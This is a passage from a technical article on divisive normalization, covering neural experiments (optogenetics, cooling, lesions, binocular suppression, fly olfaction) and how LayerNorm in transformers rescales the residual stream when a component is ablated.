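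Feedback does not disturb this result if it reaches the principal cells and the modulators with equal strength, because the second inhibitory group then makes its two effects cancel. The steady state equals the normalization equation exactly when the input gain and feedback gain are both 1, the input is constant, and each cell recurrently amplifies only itself. The paper's main simulations use 72 cells of each type per area and a more realistic pattern in which principal cells excite near neighbours and inhibit distant ones. With the feedback gain at 1, the responses stay within 0.6% of the equation, and the gap widens as the gains move away from 1. That figure is for an intact circuit, but silencing a cell in the realistic version also removes its direct excitation and inhibition of other cells, which the equation does not include.

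The proposed match with real cells is tentative. Principal cells would be pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of cortex. The modulators that set the gain would be interneurons containing the proteins parvalbumin or somatostatin, and the second inhibitory group would be interneurons containing vasoactive intestinal peptide. The paper's account of how cells would carry out some of the multiplications in the equations is speculative.

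To hide a loss, a circuit like this must also settle at its new divisor after the silencing. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, studied a simpler ORGaNICs circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory cell type. They proved that if each excitatory cell amplifies only itself, the normalized state is locally stable for any number of cells, any input and any parameter values. Local stability means that the circuit returns to its steady state after a small disturbance. For other recurrent connections, they proved local stability for the smallest circuit, with one cell of each type, and found stability in simulations of larger ones. They note that the stabilized supralinear network approximates normalization only in certain parameter ranges and has no such guarantee of stability.

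Near its steady state, the circuit of Rawat and colleagues behaves like a set of connected springs with friction, and their equations for this motion give a settling time. Suppose both cell types respond with a time constant τ, and an experimenter silences one cell in the pool of ten. With strong drive, the divisor overshoots before settling, and its remaining error shrinks by about 63% every 3.3τ. With weak drive, the same reduction takes about 5.4τ. If τ is 10 milliseconds, these times are 33 and 54 milliseconds.

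The right value of τ is uncertain. Fitting the larger model to recorded brain rhythms gave time constants between 0.2 and 3 milliseconds, which the paper describes as unrealistically short for individual neurons. A time constant of 10 milliseconds would lower the model's main rhythm from 40–60 cycles per second to 4–6. The model also treats feedback between areas as instantaneous. It is therefore a better guide to the divisor's final value than to how quickly the divisor reaches it.

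### Driving the pool directly

If cortical neurons belong to the pool, activating them artificially should suppress other neurons even when the visual input doesn't change. Nassi, Avery and colleagues tested this in two monkeys in *Optogenetic Activation of Normalization in Alert Macaque Visual Cortex* (2015). They gave excitatory neurons in V1 a light-sensitive protein that makes them fire, then shone a laser on the cortex for 200 milliseconds at a time while the monkeys looked at a gray screen. Of 249 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 137 fired more and 23 fired less.

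The protein was almost entirely in excitatory neurons, so the decreases probably came from interneurons that those neurons recruited. Nassi and colleagues think 23 is an undercount, because many neurons fired too rarely on a gray screen to show a decrease. After the laser was turned off, 62 of the 160 affected units fired below their usual rate, which is another sign of inhibition.

The monkeys then saw gratings at contrasts from 0% to 99%, combined with different laser intensities. Responses to the combination were smaller than the sum of the separate responses, and the normalization model fitted them closely across contrasts and laser intensities. The laser acts on cortex directly, so saturation in the thalamus cannot easily explain the shortfall. Cortical activity can therefore contribute to the divisor, but the experiment does not show how much it contributes in normal vision. *Mechanistic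 basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex* (2025) describes a regime in which recurrent and external inputs contribute comparably to cortical activity. If the divisor has a similar split, the hidden fraction in a strongly driven pool would be about half what the equation gives, as calculated in the previous section.

### Driving the interneurons

Interneurons inhibit one another as well as pyramidal neurons, so the effect of activating all of them is not obvious. Ingram, King and Crowder (2019), in *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*, compared two groups of anesthetized mice. Light activated every type of interneuron in one group and only those containing parvalbumin in the other. The mice saw gratings drifting in 16 directions for two seconds each, with and without the light.

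The light reduced the median neuron's response to its preferred direction by 28% in the first group and 25% in the second. Ingram and colleagues tested whether dividing each neuron's original responses by a constant or subtracting a constant better reproduced its responses under the light. Division fitted better in 61 of 64 neurons when all interneurons were active, and in 53 of 57 when only the parvalbumin group was active. Division's advantage grew with the amount of suppression.

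These results show that interneurons can divide firing rates in a working circuit, even though shunting inhibition in an isolated neuron subtracts from them. The surrounding network may explain the difference, since suppressing pyramidal neurons also reduces the excitation they give one another. However, the experimenters chose light levels at which the neurons kept the shape of their tuning curves, which favours division because it preserves that shape better than subtraction does. The light also activated all the interneurons together for two seconds, which normal vision is unlikely to do.

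### Cooling the areas above V1

Some of the pool's signal reaches V1 through higher areas. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* describes an experiment in two macaques with small cooling loops implanted next to V2 and V3. Chilled methanol pumped through the loops cooled the surrounding cortex below 20°C and stopped its visual responses. The experimenters recorded 64 V1 units before and during cooling while showing the animals gratings of different sizes.

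| High-contrast gratings | Before cooling | During cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the largest gratings (spikes per second) | 12 | 19 |
| Highest response at any size (spikes per second) | 54 | 59 |
| Share of the highest response lost with large gratings | 79% | 71% |
| Fitted width of the normalization pool (degrees of visual angle) | 1.96 | 1.72 |

Cooling mainly affected responses to large gratings, and a narrower pool explained this effect best. The model fitted worst when the experimenters held the pool width constant during cooling. In another test, on 36 units with gratings that fitted inside the receptive field, cooling did not consistently change the maximum response or the contrast that produced half of it. With low-contrast gratings of varying size, the fitted pool width also stayed about the same.

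V2 and V3 therefore seem to supply part of the outer region of V1's pool. Silencing neurons there can amplify V1 responses to large stimuli, so a loss in one area can rescale responses in another. But most of the surround suppression remained during cooling, as did the response to contrast, so these two areas cannot be the main source of V1's divisor.

### How long the divisor takes to change

The cooling experiment compared recording sessions lasting tens of minutes, and the macaque laser experiment measured interactions with gratings only from 100 milliseconds after onset, so neither shows how quickly the divisor changes. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* offers better evidence. A steady grating kept each of 106 V1 neurons firing while the grating around its receptive field changed at random every 20 milliseconds.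 The experimenters examined which surround gratings preceded each spike to determine when a grating had its greatest effect.

| Suppression from the surround | Time to peak |
|---|---|
| Equal for all orientations, average | 55 ms |
| Strongest at the neuron's preferred orientation, average | 76 ms |
| Same, input layer 4Cα | 60–75 ms |
| Same, input layer 4Cβ | about 100 ms |
| Same, output layers 2/3 | about 100 ms |

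These times include the signal's travel from the eye to V1, so a fairer starting point is the excitation that the surround causes in some cells, which peaks at 60 milliseconds on average. Suppression that doesn't depend on orientation arrives at about the same time. Orientation-tuned suppression peaks about 16 milliseconds later on average, and about 40 milliseconds later in layers 2/3.

The faster suppression is also less likely to change when a cortical neuron falls silent. It was strongest in layers that receive or relay input from one class of thalamic cells, and its speed and short range suggest that much of it begins before cortex. Tuned suppression reaches further, which is consistent with connections within V1 or feedback from higher areas. This slower part of the surround's divisor therefore seems to depend most on cortical neurons.

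Timing within the receptive field is less clear. When the changing gratings extended halfway into the receptive field, excitation peaked around 55 milliseconds and both kinds of suppression kept their timing, but most of that suppression still came from outside the field. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, separated excitation from suppression by orientation and time in awake monkeys. They found fast suppression, strongest in layers 4C and 6, and slow suppression, three times stronger in layers 2/3 and 5. The division between input and output layers is similar, except that layer 5 is also an output layer.

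Because the components arrive at different times, the pool changes during a single stimulus. In simulations based on the surround recordings, a stimulus lasting 80 to 100 milliseconds caused suppression that was nearly equal for all orientations. Tuned suppression contributed fully only when the stimulus lasted longer than about 200 milliseconds. If the same order applies after neurons are silenced, the uneven rescaling that partly restores the balance between groups of neurons would appear later than a uniform increase.

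Suppression can also outlast the activity that caused it. In the macaque laser experiment, neurons that the light had excited stayed below their usual rate for more than 100 milliseconds after it went off. Avery, Nassi and Reynolds (2018), in *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation*, tried to reproduce this with a simulated network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. The excited neurons showed this suppression when synapses acted over 100 to 200 milliseconds, but not when they acted over 5 to 10 milliseconds. However, the fast synapses better matched the start of the response, which came on average 10.4 milliseconds after the laser came on in the monkeys, 15.4 in the fast network and 25.4 in the slow one. A real circuit may well use both kinds of synapse. If so, part of a silenced neuron's contribution to the divisor would last for a tenth of a second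 or more.

The normalization equation does not include these delays. *Dynamic divisive normalization circuits explain and predict change detection* (2021) explains that static normalization is the state its circuit reaches under constant input, and that static models do not capture fast responses to sudden changes well. The hidden fractions derived from the equation therefore apply once the circuit has settled.

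Compensation in cortex thus appears instantaneous only in experiments that average over a few hundred milliseconds. Judging by the tuned suppression, the cortical part of the divisor probably takes tens of milliseconds to adjust, and slow synapses could extend this beyond 100 milliseconds. If an experimenter could silence a neuron abruptly during a steady stimulus, the first few milliseconds would approximate a frozen-scale comparison, because the neuron's spikes would be gone while the divisor still included them. Any growth in the remaining neurons' responses over the next 100 milliseconds or so would then give an estimate of the rescaling, provided that direct excitation from the silenced neuron was weak.

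## Experiments that removed or added neural activity

The normalization equation predicts that when some neurons are lost, the remaining neurons respond more strongly, provided their own drive stays the same. An experimenter can come close to this condition by removing a whole sensory input that affected the recorded response mainly through the divisor.

### Closing one eye

The world does not look dimmer with one eye closed, although the visual cortex has lost half its input. *Interocular suppression in chromoluminance patterns measured with SSVEP* traces more than a century of research to this observation. Many current models explain it by normalization, in which each eye's signal adds to the divisor of the other's. Most place this step in V1, because almost all neurons before V1 receive input from only one eye.

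In a related effect, Fechner's paradox, a light shown to one eye can look dimmer when the other eye sees a faint light than when it sees nothing. In Ding and Sperling's 2006 model, each eye reduces the weight of the other eye's signal according to its own contrast energy. A much simplified version weights each eye's signal by its share of the total, so that signals L and R combine to (L² + R²) / (L + R).

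| Left eye | Right eye | Combined response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 92 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

If both eyes receive 100 and the right eye closes, the response would fall to 50 with the divisor frozen at 200 but stays at 100 with the divisor free, so the hidden fraction is 100%. If the right eye was receiving only 10, closing it lowers the response by 0.9 with the divisor frozen but raises it by 8.2 with the divisor free, so the hidden fraction is about 1,000%. The equal pool described earlier can never hide more than 100% of a loss, because its summed response always grows with its total drive. Here the numerator grows faster than the divisor, so a weak input can lower the response more through the divisor than it raises it through the numerator.

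Recordings from human cortex show a similar pattern. Using functional MRI, Moradi and Heeger reported in 2009 that matching gratings in both eyes evoked more activity than a grating in one eye, but only when contrast was below about 10%. *Neural markers of suppression in impaired binocular vision* describes the cortical version of Fechner's paradox, in which one eye views a high-contrast pattern and adding an intermediate-contrast pattern to the other eye lowers the overall response. Only a stronger pattern raises it again. A two-stage model predicts this, and earlier functional MRI and EEG measurements agree well with the prediction.

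*Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1* compared the responses of large samples of single neurons in three monkeys when one or both eyes saw the stimulus. The median response was only marginally higher with both eyes than with either eye alone. In the model that fitted these data, division by the other eye's signal was strongest in neurons that preferred one eye, while neurons with balanced input added the two signals more. A neuron's strong preference for one eye may therefore arise partly because the other eye no longer suppresses it when that eye sees nothing.

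Not every signal from the two eyes combines in this way. *Different rules for binocular combination of luminance flicker in cortical and subcortical pathways* used EEG and pupil size to measure responses to flickering light. At higher contrasts, the EEG response to flicker in both eyes was at least twice the response to flicker in one, with no sign of suppression between the eyes. The pupil's response was about the same for both eyes as for one. Closing one eye would therefore remove at least half of the cortex's response to uniform flicker at these contrasts, and rescaling would not hide the loss.

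Closing an eye also removes the input before it reaches V1. This shrinks the divisor whether the pool consists of the inputs to V1 neurons or their spikes, so it cannot show what would happen if a V1 neuron fell silent.

### Cutting the antennal nerves of a fly

In the fruit fly's antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in its brain, experimenters can separate direct input from lateral input. The lobe has about 50 compartments called glomeruli. Receptor neurons with the same type of odour receptor all send their signals to the same glomerulus, where they excite projection neurons that pass the signal on. Interneurons connect the glomeruli, so a projection neuron receives direct input from one type of receptor neuron and lateral input from many other types.

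Olsen and Wilson (2008), in *Lateral presynaptic inhibition mediates gain control in an olfactory circuit*, removed most of the lateral input by cutting the antennal nerves just before recording. The antennae hold about 90% of the receptor neurons. The rest sit on the maxillary palp and supply their own glomeruli. Olsen and Wilson recorded projection neurons in two of the palp glomeruli while presenting 20 odours for half a second each. Responses to 18 of the odours rose significantly in one glomerulus, VM7, and responses to 13 rose in the other. No response fell in either glomerulus.

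Drugs that blocked both types of receptor for the inhibitory transmitter GABA had a similar effect on one test odour with the antennae intact, so the growth came from lost inhibition. The total activity of the antennal receptor neurons explained 73% of the variation in that inhibition across 14 odours, as expected from a broad normalization pool.

Several earlier experiments had found no such inhibition because they silenced all of a projection neuron's direct input before looking for lateral effects. Much of the inhibition acts on the terminals of that input, so with the input gone it had almost nothing to divide. A test for division therefore needs to leave some direct input in place. Olsen and Wilson reproduced the earlier result in VM7, where all 20 odours produced an excitatory lateral effect when the direct receptor neurons were removed. When those neurons were present and firing only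 at their resting rate, all 20 odours produced an inhibitory effect.

Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, then varied the two inputs independently. They mixed a "private" odour, which activates only one type of receptor neuron, with a "public" odour that activates many other types. The responses fitted this version of the normalization equation:

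R = Rmax x¹·⁵ / (σ¹·⁵ + s¹·⁵ + x¹·⁵)

Here x is the firing rate of the direct receptor neurons, and s is proportional to the activity of the whole receptor population. Olsen and colleagues fitted the equation to the mixtures, then used it to predict responses to other odours in two glomeruli. It accounted for 95% of the variance in one and 87% in the other.

In this equation, each projection neuron's divisor includes its own direct input, so losing the lateral input does not multiply every remaining neuron's response by the same factor. Suppose σ is 10 and s is 40, and cutting the nerves reduces s to 4. A neuron with a direct input of 20 rises from 24% to 69% of its maximum, while one with an input of 100 rises only from 78% to 96%. The ratio between their responses drops from about 3.3 to 1.4. Projection neurons in the flies showed a comparable change, responding more evenly across odours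 after the nerves were cut.

The pool also seems to be large. Driving a single type of receptor neuron to about 100 spikes per second only weakly suppressed VM7, so losing one glomerulus's input would probably increase the responses of the others only slightly. Losing a projection neuron might not increase them at all, because the pooled signal in the equation comes from the receptor neurons.

Both fly experiments averaged spikes over the 500-millisecond odour, which is too coarse to show how quickly the divisor changed. Liu, Li and colleagues modelled the same data (*Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses*, 2021) and needed synapses that strengthen and weaken over roughly 150 to 370 milliseconds. The measured responses therefore combine an initial burst with later adaptation.

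It is also unclear which interneurons perform the division. Strube-Bloss, Grabe and colleagues (2017), in *Calcium imaging revealed no modulatory effect on odor-evoked responses*, blocked the output of two groups of inhibitory interneurons and saw no change in glomerular responses. Other interneurons may have maintained the inhibition, whereas cutting the antennal nerves removes most of the drive to all the interneurons.

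### Adding spikes to chosen neurons

In mouse V1, experimenters can now use a focused laser to make a single chosen neuron fire while they record its neighbours with calcium imaging. As in the macaque laser experiment, the extra spikes should suppress the neighbours if the neuron belongs to their normalization pools.

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) used a laser to stimulate 518 excitatory neurons, one at a time, in awake mice viewing gratings at 10% contrast. The laser added about six spikes to the stimulated neuron over a quarter of a second, starting when the grating appeared. Across 153,689 pairs of neurons, the other neurons' activity fell by about 0.5% on average. The population's response to the stimulated neuron's preferred stimulus fell by about 2%. Neurons with similar tuning suppressed one another more than neurons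 with different tuning did, which fits the unequal pool weights that Burg and colleagues estimated from macaque V1.

The average combines increases and decreases in activity, which were typically about 5% for an individual neighbour. Neurons less than 70 micrometres from the target tended to become more active, an effect for which the normalization equation has no term. Suppression was strongest at about 110 micrometres. Measurements of individual pairs were too noisy to interpret, because each pair had 150 to 200 repeats and a reliable measurement would need about 2,500.

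The equation also predicts that adding activity raises the total, because the other neurons lose less than the driven neuron gains. A 0.5% fall would cancel all six added spikes only if the affected neurons were together firing about 1,200 spikes in the same quarter-second. Chettih and Harvey measured calcium and did not count every spike, so their result does not show what share of the added activity the network cancelled.

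Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, stimulated 160 different groups of ten neurons in 13 mice viewing a gray screen. Each targeted neuron received ten light pulses in one second. Average activity in the other neurons fell, with 5.6% becoming significantly less active and 2.3% significantly more active. Suppression increased with the total number of added pulses. When that total stayed the same, spreading the pulses over 3, 10 or 33 neurons made no significant difference to the other neurons' average activity.

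A divisor that sums activity should behave like this, but the location of the added spikes also mattered. Neurons within 30 micrometres of a stimulated neuron became more active, and those 50 to 150 micrometres away became less active. Stimulating compact groups of neurons suppressed the network more than stimulating scattered ones, possibly because the compact groups' signals converged on the same inhibitory neurons. A divisor that weights all neurons equally would not distinguish between the two.

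In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the stimulated group from 1 to 100 neurons. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups in 15 mice, again while the screen was gray. All the neurons in a group preferred the same orientation. A decoder trained on the activity that real gratings evoked then estimated which orientation the unstimulated neurons represented.

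Stimulating one or two neurons made the decoder less likely to output their preferred orientation, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely. The average activity of nearby excitatory neurons fell at every group size. Stimulating large groups mainly suppressed neurons that preferred the perpendicular orientation, so the stimulated orientation stood out more.

A shared divisor can explain the lower average but not the change in pattern. Fixed, unequal pool weights could change the pattern, but only in the same direction at every group size. Ogando and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposing pathways. Excitatory neurons with the same preference excite one another and also drive inhibitory neurons with that preference, which suppress them. The balance between the pathways changes with the number of active neurons.

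These experiments test silencing only indirectly. In the normalization equation, removing a small amount of activity is the reverse of adding it, but a neuron that fires one spike to a faint grating can lose only that spike, while a laser can add six. The added spikes may also activate inhibitory neurons that were quiet, and removing spikes cannot make a quiet neuron any quieter. The reversal with group size is another reason not to assume that the effect of a large addition predicts the effect of a small loss.

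### Destroying neurons and whole patches of cortex

Several experiments that destroyed neurons found that the surviving neurons responded less. One set of experiments was in mouse barrel cortex, which responds to touch on the whiskers. Experimenters used a laser to destroy 10 to 20 neurons that represented touch, less than 5% of the neurons in the network. Touch responses in the surviving touch neurons dropped markedly. A circuit model had predicted this drop because its touch neurons excited one another, so each relied on the others for part of its response.

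The same dependence also holds between areas. In *Cortical circuitry mediating interareal touch signal amplification*, Ryan, Sun-Yan and colleagues (2023) trained mice to touch a pole with two whiskers and imaged the primary and secondary areas for whisker touch. Each whisker has its own patch, or barrel, in the primary area. In eight mice, destroying one barrel lowered the secondary area's responses to that barrel's whisker but not to the other whisker.

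In six other mice, they destroyed the touch-responsive patch of the secondary area and recorded an average of about 2,500 neurons per mouse in the primary area. Touch responses in the primary area also fell, by a similar proportion in broadly and narrowly tuned neurons. A sham lesion elsewhere changed nothing, and the mice moved their whiskers as before.

That uniform fall looks like rescaling. The correlations among the surviving neurons did not change overall, which suggests that the lesion weakened the response but left its pattern largely intact. If the secondary area had mainly contributed to the primary area's divisor, destroying it should have made the responses grow instead, as cooling V2 and V3 did for large gratings in monkey V1. The secondary area seems to have contributed more to the drive in this circuit.

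Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, tracked the surviving neurons for longer. They destroyed 30 to 40 sound-responsive neurons in the auditory cortex of each of ten mice, about 3% of the neurons they had imaged. A second group of ten mice lost a similar number of unresponsive neurons, and nine control mice lost none. The researchers took measurements one, three, five and nine days after the ablation.

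One day after the loss of the sound-responsive neurons, the surviving neurons' best responses had not detectably changed in average strength. Their responses varied more from trial to trial, and the relationships between responses to different sounds had weakened. Best responses grew only from the third day, when those relationships had already largely recovered. Neurons that had not responded to sound before the ablation accounted for much of the recovery. Destroying unresponsive neurons had little effect on the representation of sounds.

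Rescaling should appear within a fraction of a second, so plasticity is a much better explanation for growth that begins between the first and third day, which rescaling cannot explain. The unchanged responses on the first day are weaker evidence against rescaling. The experimenters destroyed four to eight neurons in each imaged field, where about 14 to 25 typically responded to sound, but the normalization pool probably includes many neurons outside those fields. Rescaling could therefore have increased responses by only a few percent, and a loss of mutual excitation could have cancelled that increase.

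### How lost excitation outweighs a smaller divisor

A survivor that loses some excitation still responds more strongly if its divisor shrinks by a larger share than its drive. For a pool with equal weights and equal drives, the break-even point has a simple form. With S, D and d as before (the semi-saturation constant, the pool's total drive and the silenced neuron's drive), let f be the fraction of each survivor's drive that remains. Each survivor's response is unchanged when

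f / (S + f(D − d)) = 1 / (S + D)

which gives f = S / (S + d).

In the strongly driven pool of ten, where S and d are both 10, f is 0.5, so the survivors could lose half their drive before their responses fell below the original level. In the pool of a hundred, where d is 1, they could lose only 9%. In the weakly driven pool of ten, where d is 0.1, a loss of 1% would cancel the benefit of the smaller divisor. So when a few neurons in a large network are destroyed, a modest loss of excitation can outweigh rescaling.

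Recurrent amplification can make that loss large. Suppose every neuron in a group receives the same outside input c, plus input from the rest of the group equal to a fraction a of its own response. Its response is then r = c + ar, or c / (1 − a). If a is 0.8, the group amplifies its input fivefold. Destroying a tenth of the neurons lowers a to about 0.72 and the amplification to about 3.6, so each surviving neuron's response falls by 29% and the group's total response falls by 36%. With weak mutual excitation, where a is 0.2, the same damage lowers each surviving neuron's response by only about 2%.

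In a circuit like this, changes in the remaining neurons' responses add to the damage instead of hiding it. If the frozen-scale loss is the 10% that the silenced neurons contributed, which assumes that every remaining neuron keeps its original response, the hidden fraction is about −260%.

### When a network competes and when it amplifies

Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, worked out which connections determine the direction of the effect. Their simplest network has two groups of excitatory neurons, E1 and E2, and one group of inhibitory neurons. All the excitatory groups connect to themselves and to each other with strength J. The connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons have strength αJ, and those from the inhibitory neurons have strength gJ. When an experimenter adds one unit of input to E1, the activity of E2 changes by

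ψ = [J + gJ²(1 − α)] / [1 + J(g − 2) + 2gJ²(α − 1)]

When ψ is positive, driving one group raises the other, so the network amplifies; when ψ is negative, the groups compete. The numerator combines the direct excitation from E1 to E2 with the net effect of the indirect routes. It is negative only when α > 1 + 1/(gJ).

Solving the same equations with E1 held silent shows the effect of losing it. The table uses J = 0.5 and assumes E1 fired at 10 spikes per second before it was silenced.

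| Network | ψ | Change in E2 after silencing E1 | Fall in total excitatory activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: α = 1, g = 2 | 0.5 | −3.3 | 13.3 |
| Stronger inhibitory output: α = 1, g = 6 | 0.17 | −1.4 | 11.4 |
| Stronger drive to inhibitory neurons: α = 3, g = 2 | −0.17 | +2.0 | 8.0 |

Strengthening the inhibitory neurons' output weakens the amplification but never reverses it when α is 1. The surviving neurons become more active after a loss only if excitatory neurons drive the inhibitory neurons strongly enough. In the third network, the increase in E2's activity offsets 20% of the loss. Because the equations are linear, they are most reliable for small changes and less reliable when a whole group is silenced.

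Sadeh and Clopath then simulated a larger network of neurons with realistic receptive fields. When excitatory and inhibitory neurons of similar tuning were strongly connected in both directions, most moderately similar excitatory neurons suppressed each other, as in the experiment of Chettih and Harvey. The rare pairs with nearly identical receptive fields still excited each other. Broad inhibition without these specific connections did not produce the tuned suppression.

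Neurons in one circuit can therefore compete and amplify one another at the same time, and which effect an experiment finds will depend partly on which neurons are compared. The touch neurons in barrel cortex may be matched closely enough to amplify one another, whereas two randomly chosen V1 neurons usually are not. A conference abstract, *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, reports that networks in ferret V1 also switch between amplification and competition depending on visual input, and that contrast changes the strength of the suppression.

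Competition between neurons may also help a network represent stimuli accurately at low firing rates. Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, derived a network from those two requirements, and neurons with similar tuning competed in it. But one of the simplifying assumptions rules out connections between excitatory neurons, so the network lacks the mutual excitation that seems to have deepened the losses in barrel cortex.

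### Silencing part of monkey V1

*Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports the most direct test in cortex, in which experimenters silenced some neurons and recorded their neighbours on the same trials. Two monkeys reported whether they saw a faint pattern, and on a random half of the trials a laser inactivated excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1. Firing at the laser site fell by about 25% on average, so the silencing was only partial. About 300 micrometres away, beyond the reach of the light, the experimenters found 214 units whose firing changed significantly at one or more contrasts.

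| Change in the spared neurons | Share of affected neurons |
|---|---|
| Lower response at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Higher at low contrast, lower at high contrast | 28.5% |
| Lower at low contrast, higher at high contrast | 20.1% |
| Higher response at all contrasts | 8.9% |

At high contrast, where rescaling should have raised responses most, 71% of the affected neurons responded less. If the divisor had shrunk and the drive had stayed the same, every neuron would be in the last row. The neurons in the third row fit a combination of lost excitation and rescaling, because the divisor can shrink enough to outweigh the lost drive only at high contrast. The neurons in the second row show the opposite pattern, which can be explained only if the share of these neurons' drive that came from the silenced neurons grew with contrast, or if some other connection changed their response.

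All four patterns occurred within single recording sessions, so differences in the laser or the stimulus cannot explain them. Firing at the distant site did not change when the screen was blank, which is good evidence that stray light did not directly silence the neurons there. The timing is further evidence, because after the light came on, suppression took about 31 milliseconds to begin at the laser site and about 93 milliseconds at the distant site.

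This experiment is the closest cortical counterpart of a frozen-scale comparison, because its analysis separates drive from division. The experimenters fitted each neuron's responses across contrasts with a version of the normalization equation that has one term, P, for activation from the local network and another, Q, for divisive suppression. In principle, one could calculate a neuron's response with P changed by the laser and Q held at its original value. The difference between that response and the response when both change would be the divisor's contribution.

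The experiment did not physically control the divisor. In a transformer, an experimenter can store the original divisor and reuse it, but here the drive and the divisor are both estimated from the same response curve, and a change in one estimate can offset a change in the other. At any one contrast, a 20% fall in response could mean that the neuron lost 20% of its drive, or that it lost 30% while its divisor shrank by 12.5%. Only the shape of the curve across contrasts can separate the two, and the main experiment used five contrasts, most of them low. In an additional test on 54 units, five and nine contrasts gave similar estimates of the semi-saturation constant and the slope, but the test did not examine P and Q.

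The hidden fraction also cannot be calculated from this sample, which includes only units that changed significantly. The calculation requires the summed response of the whole pool, including neurons that barely changed. For about 60 milliseconds, the silenced neurons had stopped contributing while the suppressed neurons further away had not yet reacted. This delay between the two sites might offer another approach, but it was measured in neurons whose responses fell, and rescaling would have to show up in neurons whose responses grew.

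Newer methods could narrow these gaps. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* describes a system that, in a single session, maps the orientation preferences of neurons in mouse V1 and then uses light to inhibit those with a chosen preference. Silencing one such group at several contrasts while imaging the neurons around it would test how large the rescaling is and how it depends on tuning.

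## What LayerNorm does when a component is removed

Experimenters have to infer the divisor in cortex, but in a transformer they can read it directly and calculate how removing a component will change it.

### Two ways to measure the size of a vector

LayerNorm began as a way to train networks faster. An earlier method, batch normalization, standardized each neuron's input using the mean and standard deviation of that input across a batch of training examples. Its effect therefore depended on the size of the batch. It was also awkward in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence and may meet longer sequences in use than in training. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, took the mean and standard deviation across all the neurons of a layer instead, using a single example. For a vector x with n entries,

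LayerNorm(x) = a ⊙ (x − μ) / S + b

μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and S = √[(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]

Here a is the learned gain and b the learned bias, each with one number per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Models also add a tiny constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. All the entries at a given position in a text share one divisor, which is computed separately for each position.

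Doubling x doubles both x − μ and S, so the output stays the same. Ba and colleagues wanted this property because signals in a recurrent network tend to grow or shrink at every step, which destabilizes training. In a transformer, the same property can hide the removal of a component, because LayerNorm gives the same output if the residual stream vector gets shorter but keeps its direction.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that LayerNorm owed its success to the rescaling and not to the subtraction of the mean. Their RMSNorm leaves the subtraction out:

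RMSNorm(x) = a ⊙ x / S, with S = √[(1/n) Σ xᵢ²]

In one translation model, a thousand training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm, and the two versions translated about equally well. Across all the models Zhang and Sennrich tested, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64%. When the entries of x average zero, the two formulas give identical results.

### Folding away everything but the division

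A transformer multiplies the output of each normalization by a weight matrix W, which can absorb the gain and the bias. If z is the vector after the division, then

W(a ⊙ z + b) = W*z + Wb

where W* is W with its i-th column multiplied by aᵢ. A gain that doubles the third entry, for example, has the same effect as doubling the third column of the matrix. The bias becomes a fixed vector, Wb, which does not depend on the input.

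Subtracting the mean is also a linear operation. It deletes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), so researchers can delete that part from the weights that write to the residual stream and get the same result. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of transformers, performs both steps. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses the second step to speed models up, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm wherever the preceding layers can guarantee zero-mean output.

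The division is the only step that can't be treated this way, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* points out, because the divisor depends on the input. Batch normalization, by contrast, uses a stored divisor after training, so removing a component would not rescale anything.

### When removal shortens the stream

After folding, S is the length of the stream divided by √n, so the rescaling factor is simply the ratio of the two lengths. Let x be the stream (with its mean already subtracted, in the case of LayerNorm) and c the output of the component. Zero ablation leaves x − c, whose squared length is

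|x − c|² = |x|² − 2 x·c + |c|²

The dot product x·c multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. The rescaling factor is therefore

g = S / S′ = |x| / √(|x|² − 2 x·c + |c|²)

The stream gets shorter, and g rises above one, exactly when x·c > |c|²/2.

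This condition is fairly easy to meet because the stream x includes the component c. If u is everything else in the stream, then x = u + c, and the condition becomes u·c > −|c|²/2. A component orthogonal to u meets it. Removing the component lengthens the stream only if u·c < −|c|²/2, which requires the component to point partly against the rest of the stream. Removing a head that had been cancelling much of what other components wrote could therefore lengthen the stream, because their output would no longer be cancelled.

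The table shows the effect of removing a component of length 2 from a stream of length 10.

| Component's direction relative to the rest of the stream | x·c | Length after removal | Rescaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Partly aligned | 10 | 9.17 | 1.09 |
| At right angles | 4 | 9.80 | 1.02 |
| Slightly opposed | 2 | 10 | 1.00 |
| More strongly opposed | −4 | 10.58 | 0.94 |

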